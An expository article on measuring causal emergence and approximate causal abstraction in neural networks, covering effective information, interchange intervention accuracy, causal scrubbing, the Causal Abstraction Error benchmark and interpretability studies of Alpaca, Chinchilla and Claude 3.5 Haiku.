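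Hoel's answer depends on where uncertainty comes from. If the lowest level of physics is deterministic and every state has a unique successor, there is no causal emergence relative to that level. In 2016, Hoel treated whether physics meets these conditions as an open question, and now adds that it would matter only for a model of the entire universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside. Most scientific models describe open systems with noise, where different states can lead to the same effect, and coarse variables can improve on those models. We know the lowest level of a neural network model exactly, so we don't have to speculate about it.

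### What a deterministic network can gain

In a forward pass, the same activations at one layer always produce the same activations at the next, and randomness usually enters only when the system samples a token from the final probabilities. Determinism is therefore already 1 at the detailed level, so coarse-graining can raise EI only by removing degeneracy.

Hoel's 2016 paper includes an example in which a coarse description has higher EI than the parts. The system has six elements, each on or off, and an element switches on only if both of its inputs were on. Many of the 64 states lead to the same successor, so degeneracy is 0.59 and EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best coarse description has eight states, each with its own successor, and an EI of 3 bits.

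The same thing happens in the network that adds three digits. With the third digit held at zero, h₁ and h₂ have 100 possible combinations, but the output has only 19 possible values. If we choose each combination equally often, the combinations carry 4.03 bits of information about the output. If we choose each of the 19 values of the high-level variable S = a + b equally often, S carries 4.25 bits. By the original definition, this 0.22-bit gain is causal emergence. The gain disappears if we choose each value of S as often as the 100 equally likely combinations produce it.

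When every state in a system has exactly one successor, shared with no other state, there is no degeneracy to remove. EI is then at its maximum of log₂ n for n states, and any coarser description must have less. The strength in Causal Emergence 2.0 is also at its maximum of 1. If a transformer gives every input text distinct activations, then the step from text to activations has this property, and grouping the texts could not add causal power.

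### Effective information in trained networks

Hoel's group measured EI in real networks early on, in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020). They trained small networks on two standard tasks. Networks with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons were trained to identify species of iris from four measurements, and networks with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 were trained to recognise handwritten digits. To keep the digit task manageable, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and used only the digits 0 to 4.

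They set each neuron in a layer to an independent random value and recorded the next layer's response. They repeated this ten million times, sorted the activations into bins, and calculated the mutual information between the two layers, which is the effective information (EI). EI changed most when the network's errors were falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat later in training, when the network was improving only on examples it had already seen.

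Because the networks were deterministic, Mattsson and colleagues replaced determinism with *sensitivity*, the total information that the individual connections would carry if each acted alone. Degeneracy is the information lost because connections overlap. With the S-shaped activation function they used, the sensitivity of a single connection peaks at a weight of about 2.72. Larger weights push the receiving neuron to one of its limits, where it barely responds to further changes.

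In many runs, the later layers first became more sensitive and then more degenerate. Layers that the task didn't need hardly changed. These observations come from three runs per task, and the study judged the match between EI and learning by eye. It measured EI only at the level of neurons and didn't compare them with any coarser description, so it provides no evidence for or against causal emergence in trained networks.

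The method doesn't scale well. In tests with ten million samples, EI settled only in layers of up to six neurons. With eight bins per neuron, six neurons have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, while 4,096 activations would have 8⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 3,700 digits.

### Has anyone measured it in a language model?

Newer methods avoid some of this work but are still far from handling systems as large as language models. Jansma and Hoel checked all 4,140 groupings of eight states, and used a faster, approximate search for systems of up to 40 states. Six on–off neurons already have 64 possible states. Hoel describes a shortcut that estimates the gain without searching through groupings, but it needs the full table of transition probabilities, which would have about a trillion rows for 40 on–off neurons.

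Another approach is to learn the coarse variables from data. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe NIS+, a neural network that searches for a coarse-graining with high EI. They report that it found coarse variables in simulations and brain recordings.

Other researchers use a different definition of causal emergence, which Fernando Rosas and colleagues introduced in 2020. It compares how well a coarse variable V predicts its own future with how well the parts X₁ to Xₙ predict it one at a time:

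Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ now; V next)

A positive Ψ means that V carries information about its future that the separate parts don't account for. Ψ is easier to compute than EI, but it subtracts the same information several times when several parts share it. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. For schools of ten fish, with the centre of the school as V, Ψ rose from about zero to 0.98 after the first correction. Although the title refers to large systems, the paper's two test cases, one real and one simulated, had ten animals each.

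Researchers have applied measures from this family to artificial networks. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tracks Ψ during the training of reservoir networks, a type of recurrent network. Since Ψ can be negative in systems with many parts, the paper uses it only for comparisons. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related measure to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

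The closest work on language models concerns *synergy*, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of models including Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token and calculated the synergy between each pair of heads. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and networks with random weights didn't show this pattern. Removing highly synergistic heads also reduced performance on complex tasks more than removing heads that mostly duplicated one another.

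The study covered only pairs because a full decomposition is intractable for six or more parts. Its synergy scores come from the models' ordinary activity, whereas EI requires setting the activations at random. Hoel objects to measuring causation from ordinary activity because the result depends on how varied that activity is. In a ring of elements that each copy their neighbour, every element controls the next one perfectly, but the mutual information is low if the ring usually starts in the same state.

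As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of EI in a large language model, so no direct evidence supports claims that such models have or lack causally emergent levels in Hoel's sense.

### Causal strength and faithfulness

A high-level model doesn't need to be causally emergent to be faithful. For example, if eight states each lead to themselves and we sort them into two groups of four, the coarse description "each group leads to itself" is exactly right for any number of steps from any starting state. But EI falls from 3 bits to 1, and the strength in Causal Emergence 2.0 is 1 at both levels, so the coarse level adds no causal power by either measure. Hoel similarly argues that lumpability and causal closure show only that a coarse level is a valid description, and that measuring its causal contribution takes something more.

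The reverse can happen too. Aaronson's system can be extended to 100 states, where states 1 to 98 lead to state 1, and states 99 and 100 lead to state 100. If we group the first 99 states into A and call the last one B, EI rises from 0.14 bits at the detailed level to 0.96 at the coarse level, which looks like a striking case of emergence. But the coarse model gives A a 99 percent chance of staying in A, while state 99 always leads to B. Anyone who put the system into A by setting it to state 99 would get the wrong prediction every time. This error barely lowers EI because EI averages over all the states in A.

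Liu and Zhang identify this as a weakness of the original theory, which picks the grouping with the highest EI and ignores any closure defect the grouping introduces. In his 2025 paper, Hoel avoids the problem by keeping only coarse levels that match the detailed one over five steps from every starting state. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check, saying it made no significant difference to their results, though they don't show the data. That may be true for the systems they studied, but the 100-state example shows that dropping the check isn't safe in general.

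In a deterministic network, the determinism component of EI does track faithfulness. It is 1 when the coarse level is exactly closed, meaning each coarse state has a single successor, and lower when any coarse state has more than one possible successor. A researcher could therefore use determinism alone to check whether a high-level model is true, but it is an average, so rare failures like state 99 would barely lower it. Liu and Zhang report that later versions of the theory add an accuracy condition requiring the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to within a set tolerance. This is stricter than faithfulness in one respect, since a faithful model only has to get the coarse variables right.

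## How should approximate faithfulness be measured?

Beckers and Halpern remark that in most real-life settings, a mapping between a detailed causal model and a coarse one is only approximately correct. Researchers therefore need to measure how far a high-level model falls short. To do so, they have to choose which interventions to try, which inputs to try them on, how to calculate the distance between the predicted and actual results, and whether to report the average or largest distance. The same model can look excellent or poor depending on these choices.

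### A network that almost adds

We can see this by spoiling the network that adds three digits. It still computes h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b and h₃ = c, but its output is now

h₁ + h₃ + 0.12h₂

rounded to the nearest whole number. The high-level model (S = a + b, then Y = S + c) is the same as before, with h₁ as S and no role for h₂.

With the base (9, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping h₁ sets it to 9, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. But the base's h₂ is 7, which adds 0.12 × 7 = 0.84, so the network returns 12.84, which rounds to 13. For any swap of h₁, the error before rounding is 0.12(a − b), where a and b are the base's first two digits. Rounding removes this error if a and b differ by at most 4, and otherwise leaves the answer off by one.

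The table shows the results of varying the four choices when we draw the digits uniformly at random. In every row, the sources can be any digits.

| Swap | Base inputs | Distance | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | All | Same answer after rounding? | Average | 70% the same |
| h₁ | All | Gap before rounding | Average | 0.40 |
| h₁ | All | Gap before rounding | Worst case | 1.08 |
| h₁ | a and b differ by at most 4 | Same answer after rounding? | Average | 100% the same |
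| h₁ and h₂ | a and b differ by at most 4 | Same answer after rounding? | Average | 70% the same |

All five results are correct. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for S is 70 percent over all inputs and 100 percent over the narrower set, which contains 70 percent of the inputs. A researcher who tested only the narrower set could honestly report a perfect score. That score falls below 100 percent if we also swap h₂, although the high-level model predicts that swapping h₂ makes no difference because h₂ has no role in it.

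The choice of distance matters too. Rounding hides errors of up to 0.48 in the narrower set. Averaging the signed errors over all inputs gives zero, because a is larger than b exactly as often as b is larger than a. The worst-case error, 1.08, occurs only when one digit is 9 and the other is 0, which happens in 2 percent of inputs.

### Approximate causal abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the exact definition by allowing a limited error. In the notation used earlier for the commuting condition, a high-level model H is an α-approximate abstraction of a network L if

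max d(τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i))) ≤ α

where d is the distance between two high-level states, and the maximum is over all permitted interventions and all inputs. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact. For swaps of h₁ in the spoiled network, the smallest α that works is 1.08. If we could also set h₂ to any number we liked, no α would be large enough, since setting h₂ to 1,000 adds 120 to the output.

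Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d to the researcher, because people use the same model for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict whether a language model will write "is" or "are", for example, can ignore the probabilities of all other words. But they insist on testing interventions on several variables at once, since some variables have an effect only in combination.

The worst-case error, like the closure defect, can depend on a single unusual case, and a coarse model is often meant to leave such cases out. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for example, doesn't mean to overheat one corner and freeze the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore define several measures that are less sensitive to such cases. One averages the error over inputs for each intervention and takes the largest average. Another also weights each detailed way of carrying out a high-level intervention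 by how likely it is. They also consider the probability that the error is at least β. In the spoiled network, the error has a 30 percent probability of being at least 0.5 and a 2 percent probability of being at least 1.

Averages can mislead in the opposite way to worst cases. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which one model adds whole numbers and a coarser one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 + 15, the coarse model predicts 20, while the true answer, 32, rounds down to 30. The average error is 4.5, but each individual error is either ten or zero. The coarse model is off by ten when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45 percent of the time.

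It also matters whether the approximation is introduced in the high-level model or in the network. If we start with an exact high-level model and change its predictions by at most α, the result is still an α-approximate abstraction of the network. A small change to the network comes with no such guarantee, because Beckers and colleagues measure distances between activations and distances between high-level states separately, and the two may be unrelated. For example, a change that barely moves the activations could flip a yes-or-no variable.

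### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues define a general measure from which researchers can derive many others. It needs a distance, a probability distribution over interventions (including the choice of input), and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. IIA is the special case in which the distance only records whether the two outputs match, and the statistic is the average:

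IIA = average over i of [output of Lᵢ = output of H_ω(i)]

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't.

IIA is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. Researchers have to specify which activations realise S, but they don't need a formula for computing the value of S from them.

IIA is convenient, but it penalizes an answer that is off by one as much as one that is off by a million. It compares only outputs, so the high-level model can be wrong about intermediate variables without lowering its score. Standard tests also don't intervene on unmapped activations, and they set the others only to values that real inputs produce. A given score is also less informative when there are few possible outputs. If outputs are split evenly between "yes" and "no", a high-level model that guesses at random has an IIA of 50 percent.

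### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a different test, *causal scrubbing*. Researchers make only changes that should have no effect if the high-level model is right, rather than changing a high-level variable and checking the predicted effect. They replace the activations that realise S with their values on another input that has the same S, and replace unmapped activations with their values on randomly chosen inputs. Then they check whether the network's performance, usually measured as an average, is as good as before.

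Causal scrubbing does interfere with unmapped activations, but averaging can hide the effect. The spoiled network adds correctly on 70 percent of inputs. When we scrub it, h₁ and h₃ keep their values, and h₂ takes its value from a random input. Its accuracy stays at 70 percent, because a random h₂ is harmless exactly as often as the original one was. By this measure the high-level model passes perfectly, and h₂ appears irrelevant. Comparing the answers one by one, however, would show that 46.5 percent of them changed. Some went from right to wrong, and an equal number went from wrong to right.

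Causal scrubbing never changes the value of a high-level variable, so it can't test the high-level model's predictions about such changes. In an extreme case, a high-level model might treat every detail of the input as relevant at every step. No replacement would then count as harmless, so there would be nothing to test and the model would pass automatically. Causal scrubbing is stricter in one respect, because it can feed different inputs through each route between two parts of a network. The computation needed to do this fully can grow exponentially with the size of the high-level model.

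### Comparing probabilities

For a language model, checking only the most likely word discards a lot of information. Suppose a high-level model predicts "are" with probability 0.9 and "is" with probability 0.1, while the network's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both favour "are", so IIA counts this as a perfect match. The KL divergence between the two distributions captures the disagreement, at about 0.33 bits.

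Some researchers base their whole measure on such divergences. Two groups have averaged the KL divergence over interventions, which makes the measure easy to estimate from a sample. Fabio Zennaro and colleagues instead took the largest *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 1 bit. KL, by contrast, can be infinite if the high-level model rules out something that the network sometimes does. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) defines four related worst-case measures for variables with finitely many values.

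A divergence compares overall frequencies, which can match even if every individual prediction is wrong. Suppose a system receives a fair coin toss and returns the opposite side. A high-level model that predicts the same side is wrong every time, but the model and the system both produce heads half the time, so the divergence is zero. With neural networks, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the network and the high-level model separately on each input, since researchers control the input and the network adds no randomness.

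### A benchmark with known answers

It is hard to judge these measures on trained networks, because nobody knows in advance which high-level models are right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, instead used ten simulated systems with well-established explanations:

- a gas of interacting particles, described by a gas law
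- populations of predators and prey, described by standard equations
- heat spreading in one dimension, and in two
- a magnet made of many small spins
- a network of genes in fly embryos
- a logic circuit that adds small numbers
- a similar circuit simulated through its transistors' voltages
- a transformer that the compiler Tracr built from a short program
- the MOS 6502, the processor in Jonas and Kording's study, simulated as transistors, as logic gates and as instructions

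Each system has a hand-written alignment map and deliberately false versions of the explanation. In one false version for the transformer, the high-level model ranks numbers in the wrong order. For the gene network, one alignment map points to the wrong cells. In the broken processor, one bit of the accumulator is stuck at zero.

They then tested more than thirty measures, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. They wanted a measure to give at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a false one. Measures of how well an explanation reproduces ordinary outputs were unreliable because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Measures of how sensitive the output is to each input, or of whether researchers can read the explanation's variables from the system's internal state, were also unreliable. Some information-based measures gave large errors even to correct explanations.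 Measures based on causal abstraction separated true from false explanations best.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues also introduce a measure of their own, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE). The main version works as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random, and a random value for each.
2. Choose a detailed state at random from those that the alignment map converts into these values, and set the system to it.
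3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random noise. The high-level model predicts that this makes no difference, so change nothing there.
4. Run both models, convert the system's final state into high-level variables, and measure the distance between the two results.
5. Repeat, and average the distances.

A second version starts with random detailed states and works out the matching high-level values. If either version gives zero error over everything it could sample, so does the other, but they can give imperfect models different scores.

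Unlike IIA, CAE tests unmapped variables, can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and can use values that no ordinary input produces. To see whether these differences matter, Méloux and colleagues built six small systems and paired each with a false explanation that fits its ordinary behaviour. They counted a flaw as detected if a measure's scores for the true and false explanations differed significantly over 100 runs.

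| Flaw | The system | The false explanation | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An unmapped resource affects the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Backup path | Y is on if M is on, or if exactly one of two unmapped variables is on | Only M affects Y | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong middle value | M = 2X, Y = M + 3 | M = 3X, Y = ⅔M + 3 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
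| False middle step | X affects M and Y separately | X affects M, which affects Y | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Unused values | Y is on if M is at least 2 | Y is on if M is at least 1 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Missing middle step | X affects M, which affects Y | X affects M and Y separately | Missed | Detected | Detected |

IIA and the reduced version of CAE missed the hidden influence and the backup path because the unmapped variables in both systems stay at zero unless something disturbs them, and neither measure disturbs them. The reduced CAE gave the hidden influence an error close to zero, while the full version gave it an error close to one.

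IIA missed the wrong middle value because it compares only outputs. If we copy M from a source with X = 5, M becomes 10 in the system and 15 in the false explanation, but both output 13. The outputs also match for every other source. CAE detects the difference between 10 and 15. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on what the explanation claims. If the alignment map multiplied the system's M by 1.5, the "false" explanation would be exactly true. IIA doesn't require a value for M, so it can't distinguish an error about the mechanism from a difference in units.

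In the example with the false middle step, the system's rules are M = 2X + 1 and Y = 3X + 2. When X = 1, Y is 5. Copying in M from a run with X = 4 leaves Y at 5, but the false explanation predicts that Y becomes 14, so IIA detects the error.

The other two results for IIA don't match its definition. In the system with a missing middle step, copying M from the same run changes Y from 5 to 14, while the false explanation predicts no change. IIA should detect this flaw, but it didn't. It did detect the flaw that involves unused values, which it should miss because the two rules differ only when M is 1, and ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. Méloux and colleagues don't explain either result. The cause may be a detail of their implementation, such as which variables they swapped, or the noise they added to each variable. The three misses that follow from IIA's definition are therefore better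 evidence against it than the total of four.

### How far the benchmark's results carry

The evidence for testing unmapped variables comes almost entirely from the two small systems designed to require it. At most two of the ten larger systems had any unmapped variables, so step 3 had no effect on the others. In the system with unused values, disturbing the unmapped variables sometimes produced errors even for the correct explanation, which made it harder to distinguish from the false one.

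Even so, the reasoning behind step 3 is sound, because the claim that unmapped activations don't matter needs its own test. The result depends on how much we change those activations. In the spoiled adding network, changing h₂ by 1 changes the output by 0.12, which usually disappears after rounding, while changing it by 100 changes the output by 12. Researchers should therefore report the noise they used, just as they report their inputs.

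CAE seems to work as a graded measure, at least for gases. At low density, Méloux and colleagues found errors in predicting pressure of about 0.02 for the ideal gas law and 0.01 for the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the particles and the attraction between them. (The ideal gas law did slightly better at predicting volume or temperature, but each figure comes from only ten samples.) As physicists would expect, the error of the ideal gas law rose steadily as the gas was compressed, the Van der Waals equation stayed accurate for longer, and both failed almost completely at high densities.

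When one explanation builds on another, the combined error is also at most the sum of the two errors. Suppose a gate-level model of a processor has an error of 0.02 relative to the transistors, and an instruction-level model has an error of 0.03 relative to the gates. The instruction-level model's error relative to the transistors is then at most 0.05. Méloux and colleagues prove this for *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, provided that researchers sample interventions in matching ways at each level. The result doesn't hold in this simple form for KL divergence.

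Language models are a much harder case than anything in the benchmark. The benchmark's only neural network was compiled from a program, so the network's correct explanation was known from the start. In several other systems, the simulator already calculated the coarse quantities, such as pressure or the number of prey, so the alignment map was trivial. CAE also needs a rule for generating detailed states that match a high-level value. Few researchers could say which activation patterns count as "plural", but with IIA they can copy a pattern from a sentence with a plural subject. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE only evaluates an alignment map someone has already supplied, and that a sufficiently convoluted map could still let a bad explanation pass.

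### How many interventions are enough?

In most of the benchmark's systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a false explanation from a true one. Méloux and colleagues also tested whether larger networks need more. They used Tracr to build transformers that rank the numbers in lists of length 2 to 15. The false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which it ranked highest instead of lowest. In a random list of ℓ numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ.

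The number of interventions needed to detect the error with 95 percent reliability rose in proportion to ℓ, at roughly 2.5ℓ. The transformers also grew with ℓ, but the increase closely followed what the rarity of the error predicted. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a high-level model is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the probability that n independent random tests all miss the error is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, so about 300 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects 1 percent of cases. The number of tests is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion, though each test takes more compute on a larger network.

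Large networks can therefore be tested despite their complexity. A sample of a few thousand interventions can show that a high-level model is right more than 99 percent of the time, even if there are far too many possible interventions to try them all. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

Random testing is much less reassuring about rare failures. To find an error that affects one case in a million, researchers need about three million tests, and one in a billion takes three billion. If people send a language model a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about a thousand times a day. Even in the spoiled adding network, the worst errors affect only 2 percent of inputs, so 30 random tests would miss them more often than not.

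The value of p also depends on how researchers choose their tests. If an error appears only when three particular activations change together, random tests may almost never find it, while someone who suspects those three may find it easily. Someone trying to make the network misbehave won't choose inputs at random either. Random testing can show only that failures are uncommon under the conditions tested. To rule failures out, researchers would have to test every case, as we can with the million pairs of inputs to the adding network, or prove something about the network's functions.

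### What a certified score guarantees

Even an average score is hard to estimate reliably from samples, because researchers often check the score while the tests are running, stop when it seems good enough, or concentrate on cases where they expect failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error margins that remain valid despite these habits.

If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, and each test gives a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula applies. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true average is within

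√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the average in the sample. For 1,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points. But the formula allows a 5 percent chance of error each time someone uses it. A researcher who checks after every test gets many chances to be misled, and may stop at a moment when the score happens to be too high.

Asiaee replaces the single margin with a *confidence sequence*, a series of margins that are all correct at once with 95 percent probability. The simplest version divides the allowed 5 percent chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with smaller shares for larger samples. This widens the margin to about 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the scores vary. It simulates a series of bets against each possible value of the true average, and rules out the values against which a gambler would have won a lot of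 money. In Asiaee's experiments, this version typically reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

Researchers can also direct some of the tests at suspected failures. They then weight those tests less, in proportion to how heavily they oversampled them, so that the average score still describes the original mix of interventions. In practice this brought little benefit. The better of two targeted methods typically took 118 tests to show that one simplified network was less than 70 percent faithful, compared with 88 for purely random sampling. The same method took 3,800 tests to certify another network as at least 90 percent faithful, while random sampling took 1,217.

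The main experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified one of its layers from 512 units to 256 and then swapped some of the remaining units between images. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99 percent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 90 percent faithful. When the chance was 50 percent, the same network agreed only 69 percent of the time. The choice of distance measure also mattered more with heavier swapping. In one comparison, the estimated fidelity was 67 percent when Asiaee counted matching answers and 58 percent when he used a measure based on KL divergence, a gap too large to be due to chance.

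Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, on a task where the model must identify which of two people received something. When the prompt was corrupted, restoring the normal activations of 13 attention heads recovered about 97 percent of the model's usual preference for the right name. It took 357 tests to certify that the true average was at least 95 percent. This result concerns which parts of the model matter and doesn't establish what they compute, so it isn't yet a test of a high-level causal model.

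The guarantee covers only the average of the chosen score over the stated inputs and interventions. For example, a researcher could correctly certify that the spoiled adding network is at least 99 percent accurate on inputs where a and b differ by at most 4, but the network would still get 9 + 0 + 0 wrong. Because the guarantee concerns an average, a certified fidelity of 99 percent is also compatible with complete failure in one case out of every hundred. Asiaee notes that the guarantee can't show that the score measures the right thing or that the proposed explanation captures the causal structure. If a researcher tests many explanations and reports the best one, the margins are too narrow unless the researcher corrects for the selection.

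## What high-level causal models have been found in large language models?

For several narrow tasks, researchers have found small causal models that correctly predict the effects of many interventions on a large language model. These tasks include checking whether a price lies between two limits and choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Researchers find these models either by proposing an algorithm and searching the network for its variables, or by tracing how the network produced one output and simplifying the trace.

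### Distributed alignment search

Researchers rarely know in advance which rotation of a network's activations will separate its variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples. It works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, and choose one of its variables.
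2. Choose a place in the network, such as the activations for one token at one layer, and a number of coordinates, k.
3. Start with a random rotation of those activations.
4. Carry out a distributed interchange intervention, replacing the first k rotated coordinates of a base input with those of a source input.
5. Work out what the algorithm would output if its variable took the source's value. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves towards this answer.
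6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with many pairs of inputs. Only the rotation changes, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs that played no part in the training.

When k is 1, the swap has a simple formula. If b is the list of base activations, s is the list of source activations and a is a direction of length 1, then

new activations = b + ((s − b) · a) a

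where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there are just two activations, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (5, 0). Measured along a, the base has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and the source has the value 3. The swap changes the base to (1.48, 2.64), which has the value 3 along a and is unchanged at right angles to it. DAS searches for a direction in which this edit has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

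The search procedure DAS revealed both comparisons in the network trained on the puzzle with two pairs of objects. Its IIA was 100 percent, while the best score from a search through groups of neurons was 60 percent. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation. DAS again reached 100 percent, with one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. These scores may be too high because they come from the same pairs used to train the rotations, which skips step 7.

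Geiger and colleagues then found that they could split the variable for "implies" almost perfectly into one part for each word. Copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them, so the perfect score didn't show that BERT had computed the relation by that layer. They couldn't split the puzzle network's variable this way, which suggests that the network had compared the objects.

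### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Plain DAS needs a separate run for every value of k, so a list of 4,096 activations needs thousands of runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Boundless DAS*, which avoids these separate runs by learning how many coordinates to swap while it learns the rotation. At first it mixes base and source values in adjustable proportions. As training continues, each coordinate moves towards being swapped completely or not at all.

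Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. They compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | What the tested variables represent | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
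| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 86% | About 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The price halfway between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | 72% | About 60% |

Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55, the base amount is $9.50, and the source amount is $3.50. If we copy the answer to "Is it below the upper limit?" from the source, the algorithm with both boundaries predicts that the output will change from no to yes. If we copy the answer to "Is it above the lower limit?", it predicts no change, because both amounts are above $1.30.

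Both successful algorithms can be faithful to Alpaca, because the first is the second with one of its variables folded into the rule for the output. The other two algorithms did only slightly better than a random rotation. All four scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best result over several layers, many token positions and three training runs. Each successful variable represented a single yes-or-no answer but took up 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400 numbers.

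The alignments generalized well to new settings. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94 percent on the first range and 95 percent on the second. It was 83 percent both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These tests matter because DAS can find a spurious alignment even in an untrained network. In the untrained network that Wu and colleagues tried, the IIA reached 69 percent but fell to zero on the new prompts.

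All four algorithms always give the right answer, so none can explain why Alpaca is wrong 15 percent of the time. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with both boundaries still had an IIA of 71 percent. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same variables in these cases and narrowly miss the right answer.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied how a model ten times larger, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time on a standard exam, while a version with seven billion parameters did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers investigated how Chinchilla finds the right letter once it has identified the right answer, but did not try to explain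 how it identifies that answer.

Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has an MLP and 64 *attention heads*, the parts of the attention step that each select which earlier tokens to read from, for a total of 5,200 components. Every component adds its result to the same running list, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the total increase. When they copied these 45 components' activations from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly gave the answer to the first question.

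The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. A head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each earlier token, and it reads mainly from tokens whose keys match the query. At the end of the prompt, these heads read from the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues summarised this in a short program:

1. Number the answer labels in order.
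2. Get the number of the correct answer from earlier parts of the network.
3. Find the label with that number.
4. Raise the score of the letter at that label.

The queries and keys could be reduced to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference.

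The variable represented by the three dimensions combines an answer's place in the list with something specific to the usual letters. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The change shouldn't have mattered if the dimensions represented only place. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

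Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result as a disappointment for interpretability. It shows that the short program covers fewer prompts than its wording suggests. But Lieberum and colleagues chose the three dimensions using only questions labelled A to D, so a simplification based on more varied labels might have worked better.

### How attribution graphs are built

In the Alpaca study, researchers had to propose algorithms before they could test them. Anthropic has since published a method for looking for a model's intermediate steps on a single prompt without proposing an algorithm first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

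The method replaces the network's MLP neurons with *features*, artificial neurons that are each active on few inputs and are often easier to label. A feature might be active on text about Texas, for example. The steps are:

1. Train the features to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The result is a *cross-layer transcoder*, and the network that uses it in place of the MLPs is the *replacement model*.
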